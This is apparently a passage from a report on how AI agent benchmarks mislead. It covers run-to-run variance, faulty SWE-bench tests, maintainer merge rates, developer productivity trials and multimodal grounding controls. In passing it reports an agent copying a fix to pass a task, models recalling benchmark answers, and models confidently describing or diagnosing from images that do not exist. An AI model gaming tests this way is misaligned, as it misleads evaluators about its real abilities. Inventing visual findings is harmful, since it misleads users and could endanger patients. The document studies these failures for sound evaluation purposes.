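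Raising the average pass rate to the fifth power gives the wrong pass^5 when tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that passes the same 80% of tasks every time and always fails the rest has an average pass rate, pass@5 and pass^5 of 80%.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings. Each combination was run ten times on all 500 tasks. For each combination, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points from a single run may be noise. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the variation, partly because the hardware and software that run a model also introduce small differences.

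One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview with the harness used in its training, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent therefore solved some tasks dependably, others almost never, and many only some of the time.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

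*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 airline tasks that an earlier review had flagged. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail, or changed the format of the data.

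They measure outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent passed the task. Five passes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent fails consistently, so the measure has to be read together with accuracy.

Outcome consistency was low across the models, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. The formula may also contribute, because a weak model gets a perfect consistency score on any task it always fails.

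The study combines consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up when conditions change) and predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) into an overall score. That score improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The score's gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. However, recent models were noticeably better at stating an appropriate level of confidence, and they broke fewer of the airline's rules.

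If an agent sometimes fails, its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it fails the same tasks each time, so reliability has to be measured separately. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. The researchers accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its τ-bench results rest on just 26 tasks. How much reliability improved also depends on how the researchers defined and weighted the measures, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. They corrected a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so figures from that version may be wrong.

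The finding about repeated runs requires fewer of these choices. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to warn evaluators against presenting single-run results as proof of reliable capability. It also recommends publishing how much each task's results vary between runs.

### Errors outside the interval

All these intervals assume that the recorded passes and failures are correct. After the audit of the invented agent's passes, its final score could be 14, 15 or 16 out of 20, depending on how it does when the repaired tasks are rerun. The Wilson interval is 48% to 85% for 14 passes and 58% to 92% for 16. Until the reruns are finished, an evaluator who wants to cover all three outcomes should report 48% to 92%.

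No interval corrects for unrepresentative tasks. Suppose the evaluator wrote 300 independent tasks with complete instructions and the agent passed 255 of them. The Wilson interval would be 81% to 89%. But if half of the software firm's jobs have incomplete instructions, and the agent completes only 40% of those and 85% of the rest, its success rate across the firm's work is about 63%. Adding another 300 tasks with complete instructions would narrow the interval but not bring it closer to 63%.

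## What coding tasks show about software engineering

Four of the invented agent's five bug fixes were valid passes. It copied the fifth, so that task still needs a rerun. Even if the agent passes the rerun, fixing bugs is only one part of a software engineer's job, and a bug-fixing task with hidden tests measures little of the rest.

| Part of the job | Example | What a repair task with hidden tests records |
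|---|---|---|
| Settling requirements | Finding out what a customer means by "the export is slow" | Nothing, because a written description replaces the conversation |
| Designing | Choosing how a program should store its data | Only choices that change a test result |
| Changing code | Repairing a fault | Whether the changed program passes the tests |
| Reviewing | Judging a colleague's change | Nothing |
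| Maintaining | Keeping the code easy to change next year | Whether existing features still work today |
| Operating | Releasing the program and dealing with crashes | Nothing |

Pass-or-fail scoring also counts all failures equally. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project poses a very different risk from one that fails because of a small syntax error.

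### How SWE-bench tasks are made and graded

The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user reports a fault or asks for a change in a post called an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the code. SWE-bench includes only issues resolved by a merged pull request that also changed the project's tests.

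The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. The grader then applies the patch and runs some tests that failed on the old code, along with others that passed on it. The patch must pass all of them. The grader therefore judges the agent's repair using tests that a developer wrote to check a different repair.

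OpenAI paid for a clean-up of the original set. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the benchmark's 500 tasks. Nearly half come from the web framework Django, and five projects supply over 80%. The experts who screened the tasks estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. These estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers do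 four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Amazon classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests.

The way the creators collected the tasks explains much of this. Pull requests that change the tests and resolve a clearly described issue tend to be small, isolated repairs, and expert reviewers removed many vaguely described issues. In a coverage grid like the software firm's, nearly all 500 tasks would fall into the cells for short repairs with complete instructions. Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small to medium issues in Python projects. They didn't extend this conclusion to software engineering as a whole, partly because most engineers work on private code that no model has seen.

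### OpenAI's two audits

That conclusion depended on the assumption that few tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain had inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was flawed.

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

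In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a pull request that resolved three issues. The agent was given only one, but the tests covered all three.

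The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 often failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, an agent that solved every other task would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. OpenAI didn't review the tasks that o3 usually passed, where tests that accept bad work are most likely to be found.

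Some models had information about SWE-bench Verified tasks beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of Django had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

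The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected the next day, citing an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks that relied partly on Claude's analysis. It describes many tests that barely checked the required behaviour. In one task, users should have been able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. In another, the tests passed only code that repeated a mistake by the project's developers, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

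OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each task, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it. The two reviews differed most over tests that checked too little. This was the engineers' most common choice of fault on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the real share of broken tasks could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or discarded 480.

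The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks passed. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. Using the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 did. Some of these passes may reflect good work, because an agent can write a complete solution even when the tests are weak, or happen to choose the name that a strict test expects. A reader can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount, because strict tests lower it and weak tests raise it.

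### From passing tests to a merged change

Even perfect tests would miss much of what maintainers care about, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, covering 95 tasks and five models, and decided whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers weren't told which patches were written by humans and which by AI.

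The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides the agents' merge rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = (pass rate × share of passing patches that maintainers would merge) / 0.68.

This counts every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable. METR checked that assumption on a small, non-random sample of failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work.

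On average, the pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the raw merge rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. If P is the average pass rate and M the average raw merge rate, then

P − M = 34.9 and P − M/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives M ≈ 23% and P ≈ 58%. Out of 100 tasks, then, the agents passed the tests on about 58, and the maintainers would have merged about 23 of those patches. Dividing by 0.68 raises the 23 to about 33. By this calculation, about 42% of the passing patches fell short of the human standard, and METR's summary puts the share at roughly half.

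The human rate is the right comparison because a merge decision depends on the reviewer as well as the patch. If the 58 passing patches had been the human originals, the maintainers would have rejected about 18 of them too. Comparing the agents with a perfect score would count all the disagreement among reviewers against them. METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers accept a good patch 68% of the time, whoever wrote it, and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted rate overstates the agents' performance.

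Other features of the study favoured the humans. Their patches had usually gone through rounds of feedback before the projects merged them, while the agents had one attempt. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, or guessed from the style which ones an AI had written. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The researchers say they aren't claiming that the agents can't write mergeable code, because better prompts or a chance to respond to feedback might fix many of the problems.

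The 68% is also imprecise. It is based on 47 patches, which gives a Wilson interval of 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. The agents' adjusted rate could therefore be from about 29% to 42%, still well below the 58% that passed the tests. The gap also varied widely between projects, from 18 percentage points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and three projects are too few to estimate it for software in general.

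Maintainers rejected some patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's standards, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. METR also tried a more lenient measure, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, and the agents' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores. Using the maintainers' standard also shortened Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time) from about 50 minutes to 8.

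Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was the newest model in the study, so the gap may be different today. METR found some evidence that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR left out the one model that was not state of the art at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

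### Developers' speed and finished software

A patch that a maintainer would merge may still not save anyone time, since a developer has to explain the task to the agent, wait for the result and check it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured the time directly in a METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer described a task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools for it.

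Tasks took developers 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. At the time, the best models could solve about half the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Defining the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can increase the number of lines or pull requests without increasing useful work, for example when a developer splits one change into three. But the result covers a narrow setting, because these developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects had very high standards. Becker and colleagues say it doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models won't speed up the same developers.

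In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to find out whether later AI tools sped developers up. It recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time per task with AI was −18% for returning developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the real speedup was larger. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour made recruitment even harder. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on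 something else while the agent ran.

Company records avoid the recruitment problem but introduce others. METR (2026), in an article on a survey of AI users, notes that observational data cover a wide range of tasks but typically suffer from selection effects. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. The company's chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of merged pull requests. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for general trends.

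Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with experience, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were also larger, which counts against the idea that developers had merely split their work. The gain was concentrated in newer projects and barely present in old ones, which may help reconcile this result with METR's first trial. The researchers call the effect an upper bound because the company was enthusiastic about AI and placed no limits on its use.

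Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without a comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, although that measure misses problems nobody has noticed yet. The company's count of merged pull requests didn't include any of this extra work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review in AI developers' public projects. Human reviewers typically checked a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of those without, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. However, the gap disappears when contributors are weighted differently, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people.

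In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to finished software. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Output per developer | After adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to no AI |
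|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

More new apps also appeared in some of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production with equal weights (chosen here only to keep the example simple), this corresponds to

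Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI output that enters the stage, H is human effort and Y is the result. All three start at 1. Doubling A raises Y by only 21%, and even an unlimited A raises it by only 26%, because somebody still has to review and release the work.

The study can't show that bottlenecks are the only cause. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. New apps may also need time to find users. Still, the study shows how a high pass rate can coexist with a modest increase in releases. A repair benchmark measures one step, and speeding up that step has a limited effect if the other steps take as long as before.

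### What the benchmarks do well

The benchmarks are still useful. Each valid pass proves that an agent can make that particular repair under the test conditions. Thousands of runs are also cheap compared with paying maintainers by the hour, and benchmarks avoid the problem of human participants who refuse to work without AI.

Benchmarks can also track progress despite their flaws. In eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, a gain of about 417 tasks. Even if the earlier model had failed all 249 broken tasks and the later one had passed them all, at least 168 of the additional passes would have been on tasks the engineers did not judge broken. Some of those solutions could have been memorised, but OpenAI found much less evidence of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. The models did become better at this kind of work, although the 57-point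 gain doesn't measure the improvement precisely.

The benchmarks are also useful for ranking models, because every model faces the same tasks and most flaws affect all of them. METR says its merge study is no reason to stop using them to compare models. The rankings are most reliable when the differences are large and the claim is about passing tests. In the merge study, GPT-5 passed about as many tasks as the best Anthropic models, but the maintainers found its code quality substantially worse.

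The scoring rule can also change how agents rank. Chen and colleagues compared eight agents on the leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks about making programs faster. The order differed between the leaderboards for 9 of the 28 pairs of agents. One reason is that SWE-fficiency weights an agent's worst results so heavily that ten of its 498 tasks can determine 58.5% to 82.8% of the score.

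### The widest claim a small coding suite supports

A better-designed suite can test more of the job. Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 13 projects for *EngramBench* in which an agent builds a business system from a list of requirements, usually over 25 to 30 rounds of conversation with a simulated user. Hidden tests check, among other things, whether the system survives a crash and handles many requests at once. These projects cover some design and some of the conditions that matter in operation. But the requirements are fixed from the start and the simulated user adds no new ones, so a good result wouldn't show that an agent can work out what a customer needs.

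The invented agent's repair tasks could support, at most, a claim like this: "In one attempt with this harness, the agent usually produces a patch that passes hidden tests when the fault is small, the description is complete and the project resembles those in our sample." Even this claim requires a successful rerun of the copied repair, a check that the tests accept correct work and reject incorrect work, and more than five tasks. The five multi-hour builds support a similar claim about new programs, with a lower and even less certain success rate.

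The next claim would be that maintainers accept the agent's repairs about as often as a person's. To support it, the evaluator needs maintainers from several projects to judge a mix of agent and human patches without knowing who wrote which. Suppose they would merge 68% of the human patches and 34% of the agent's. The evaluator would then need about 33 independent patches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the two rates are about equal would take many more patches.

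## What image and screen tasks show about multimodal grounding

A model's answer or action is grounded when it depends on the right part of an image, screen, sound recording or video. The invented agent passed four of its five chart tasks, but in one of those four it never looked at the chart. That pass may show that the agent is resourceful, but it is not evidence of multimodal grounding.

Suppose a bar chart shows a shop's monthly sales, and the question is which month was best. A model can recognise the picture as a bar chart of monthly sales without comparing the bars. It can also answer "December" without comparing them, because shops usually sell most before Christmas, so a correct answer of "December" doesn't show whether the model read the chart. If the tallest bar is April's, a correct answer is much better evidence of grounding, because few people would guess April.

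### Four control tests

An evaluator can test for grounding by changing what the model sees and leaving the question alone.

| Control | In the sales example | What a grounded model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Ask the question without the chart | Ask for the chart, or do no better than the text allows |
| Swap the image | Supply another shop's chart | Give the best month in the new chart |
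| Edit the detail that matters | Make May's bar the tallest | Change its answer from April to May |
| Ask for the evidence | Have the model mark the part it used | Mark April's bar |

The edit is the most informative of these because everything else stays the same. It works best with a second edit that shouldn't change the answer, such as making the bars green. The same logic applies in Harding and Sharadin's test of addition, where the answer should change with the numbers but not with the wording. The evaluator has to avoid introducing contradictions, though. If the chart also prints the sales figure above each bar, changing only the height makes the two disagree, and the model could reasonably answer from the printed number.

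Pointing is weaker evidence, since a model could work out the answer from the text and then find the matching bar. The evaluator can check by covering the marked part and asking again. If the model still gives the right answer with the same confidence, it probably got it from another source.

The easiest control is to remove the images and measure how much accuracy changes. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly with the images and 45% without them. The images add 25 percentage points. If the model with images still solves every question it solved without them, the images let it solve about 45% of the questions it had failed (25 of 55 percentage points).

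That 45% is a minimum. The model will have guessed some answers correctly without the images, and it may get those questions wrong when it sees the picture. If so, it must have solved more of the other 55% to reach the same total. Recording the results question by question would show whether this happened.

The ratio of the text-only score to the score with images, 45/70 or 64%, can overstate how much of the model's ability comes from the text, because it depends on how easy it is to guess. With four options per question, a model that can answer 27% of the questions and guesses the rest will score 45%, and one that can answer 60% will score 70%. The text then accounts for only 44% of the questions the model can answer. Images let the model answer 45% of the questions it can't answer from the text alone, with or without this correction.

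### Answering without the images

Two benchmarks released in 2024, MMStar and MMMU-Pro, were designed to leave out questions that a model could answer from the text alone. MMMU-Pro is a stricter version of MMMU that omits the questions text-only models had solved. MMMU tests college-level questions in 30 subjects. Newer models can still answer many of MMMU-Pro's questions without the pictures.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of images and videos. They asked the same questions with and without the visual material, and didn't tell the models when it was missing. Without it, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

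Guessing inflates these ratios. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would still score about 50%, keeping 71% of its accuracy. MMMU-Pro results are easier to interpret because each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported results of the three models for which Asadi and colleagues give exact counts.

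| Model on MMMU-Pro | With images | Without images | Gain from images | Minimum share of the remaining questions solved with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 points | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 points | 54% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 points | 37% |

All three models did far better than chance without the images, so an MMMU-Pro score partly measures knowledge and text reasoning. They also did much better with the images, so they were using them. Asadi and colleagues report that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model on every benchmark, but their counts for Gemini-3-Pro contradict this on two medical and scientific tests. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, the model scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

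The wording of the control can also affect the score. In 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. It did better in five. An evaluator who uses only the "best guess" version may therefore underestimate how much a model can do without the image.

When asked 200 questions about nonexistent images, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed, models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, rather than mentioning that there was no image. These descriptions resembled the ones they gave of real images. A written explanation that refers to a shadow on the left lung is therefore poor evidence that the model detected a shadow.

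Researchers trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Memorised answers can't explain this, because the test questions were new to the model. More likely, questions made the same way share patterns of wording that give away the answers. Making a parallel set by the same method, or keeping that set private, wouldn't remove those patterns.

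Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. The other 75% were not necessarily answerable from the text, because if three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. The method also leaves a set of questions that is unusually hard. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter had removed the questions that GPT-5.1 guessed correctly, as happens with any set screened on a model's own failures.

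The researchers say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Even for those models, the evidence is thin. Their order changed on two of three benchmarks, but both times GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places with gaps of only one or two points. A better filter would remove only the questions that a model solves repeatedly across several attempts without the image.

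The results for Gemini-2.5-Pro also show why the last column of the table gives minimums. With images, the model solved 68% of all the questions and 68% of the 428 that survived the filter, so it must have solved about 884 of the 1,302 that the filter removed. It had solved 858 of those removed questions without images. If it had also solved all 858 with images, it would have solved only about 26 of the other 444, or 6%. That is hard to believe when it solved 68% of the surviving questions, so it must have failed many questions with the image that it had answered correctly without the image.

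### Screen tasks without the screen

An agent working on a computer can also avoid using the image, because it can often reach the same file by typing commands. *OSWorld*, the desktop benchmark mentioned earlier, had 369 tasks when it appeared in 2024. People could do over 72% of them, and the best model could do 12%. The grader checks the computer's final state, regardless of how the agent reached it.

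Epoch AI examined the 361 tasks that most evaluators use. One reviewer classified every task, and a second checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor, need only a terminal. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. One of these is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a person would do with the mouse but a program can do in a few lines. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets even though its harness offered no tool for running code.

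A higher *OSWorld* score could come from better programming, better guesses about vague instructions, or repairs to the benchmark, whose makers revised most of the instructions in July 2025. METR found shorter time horizons in visual computer use, which suggests that this skill need not improve along with programming.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a researcher's blog post, tested the command-line route on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the benchmark, using two coding agents with no special method for controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%. The same models scored about 78% when they worked through the screen. The post also gives audited scores of 71.8% and 68.5% for the coding agents, which would leave a much smaller gap. With or without the audit, an agent can pass about half of a "computer use" benchmark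 without showing that it can locate a button on the screen.

Some high scores are better evidence of visual skill. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without coding actions or the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen. Epoch AI counted 45% of the tasks as needing little or no clicking. Even if Fable 5 passed all of those, it would still have passed about 75% of the rest (41 of the remaining 55 percentage points). This estimate is approximate because the count comes from an earlier version of the tasks and Fable 5's score comes from a single run. But it supports the claim that the model can read and operate ordinary desktop programs in short tasks.

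### Reading the program's state first

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal, using receipts from a mailbox and charges from a bank account, and a new email can change the task halfway through. The tasks are harder to finish with a few commands, but agents still differ greatly in how much they use the screen. For GPT-5.5, 78% of its effort went to code, files and programming interfaces. For Opus 4.7, about 37% went to these and 37% to the graphical interface.

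Yet GPT-5.5 had the higher average partial score on tasks labelled as needing visual and spatial precision, 51.2% compared with 43.9%. This result alone doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 sees better, because the label doesn't show how the agent did the task. The researchers also read the run logs and recorded whether the agent handled the intended difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it, which included runs where it took a shortcut. An evaluator making a claim about grounding could limit the report to the first two groups.

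Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, took the code-first approach further. They describe the screen as a function of the program's state,

o = f(s),

where s includes the files and data and o is the picture on the screen. Different states can produce the same picture. A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain that number or a formula that adds up to it, and no amount of visual skill can distinguish the two from a screenshot. Clicking on the cell would reveal the formula but takes extra steps. A program can read the cell directly.

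StateAct's main agent works through commands, Python and a file editor. It can open image files, such as a scanned receipt, but it can't see or control the live screen. It passes steps that require the screen, such as dragging an object across a canvas, to a second agent that can see and control it. Another agent handles web pages, mostly by reading their underlying text. When the main agent reports that it has finished, a separate checker inspects the saved result without access to the main agent's account of its work.

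| Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks completed in full | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Working from screenshots | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |

StateAct used its screen agent on only 28 of the 108 tasks, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The model was the same throughout, so better vision can't explain the higher score. StateAct completed about seven more tasks, which could be partly luck. The command-line version did worse than the screenshot version, but it also lacked StateAct's assistants and final checker, so the difference doesn't measure how much seeing the screen helps.

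In a more direct test, SFR-CUA, a smaller model that is much weaker on its own, replaced the screen agent. On OSWorld-Verified, StateAct's partial score barely changed (81.9% to 81.1%), so a high score from such a system is almost no evidence of its screen agent's visual ability. On OSWorld 2.0, the score fell from 61.6% to 43.2%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to harder visual steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because if only the 28 tasks that originally used the screen agent had scored lower, they would have lost an average of 71 points each. The weaker screen agent probably also disrupted other tasks, or the main agent used it more often.

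Low scores need the same caution, because an agent can fail a task without failing the visual part of it. It might read every receipt correctly and then apply the wrong expense rule. Of the 79 tasks that StateAct didn't fully complete, Yang and colleagues attributed 38 to reasoning errors, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction.

### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are not comparable

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score and Opus 4.8's 20.6% from June measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a threefold improvement in three months.

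The 20.6% is the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 completed in full. The 72.6% is a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint an agent reaches. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Opus 4.8's partial score in the same run was 54.8%. Completed tasks contributed 20.6 points of that score, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. An agent can earn many points on an expense claim by collecting the right receipts and choosing the right account codes, even if it never submits the claim.

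The partial scores of 54.8% and 72.6% aren't directly comparable either. Opus 4.8 attempted all 108 tasks in the June release. Astra's score comes from the August release and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. According to Steel.dev, which tracks the results, the two releases differ in both tasks and grading.

OpenAI also lists other models' scores on the August offline set, which allow a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra led Opus 5 by 2.4 points, on fewer than 108 tasks.

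The announcement doesn't give Astra's full-completion rate. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from a partner in the project, includes a run of Opus 5 with a partial score of 73.1% and a full-completion rate of 33.3%. Astra's rate could be similar, but a partial score isn't enough to determine it. The leaderboard itself lists two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort, with full-completion rates of 44.3% and 31.4%, and doesn't explain the difference.

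### Whether the route matters

Someone who wants an expense claim filed may not care whether the agent looked at the screen. On this view, an evaluator who forbids commands is testing the agent under an artificial handicap, like forbidding an accountant to use spreadsheet formulas. StateAct's results support this view, since it completed more tasks at about a ninth of the cost. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* also argues for agents that move freely between the command line and the graphical interface. *OSWorld 2.0* allows agents to use both, since it scores only the final state.

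This is a good argument if the agent will work in conditions like those of the test, but the same route may not exist elsewhere, as with copied answers. A hospital's old booking system may be accessible only through the screen, and a tumour may be visible only in the scan. *OSWorld 2.0* also found that GPT-5.5's code-heavy approach did worse when a task's restrictions appeared only in the visible steps. An agent that writes directly to a database could miss a warning that anyone using the form would see.

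Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from nonexistent scans, skin photographs and other medical images, 200 times for each kind. It often described a disease, including cancers and heart attacks that need urgent treatment. A model that can score well without images might do the same when a patient's photograph fails to upload, and nobody could tell this from its ordinary test score.

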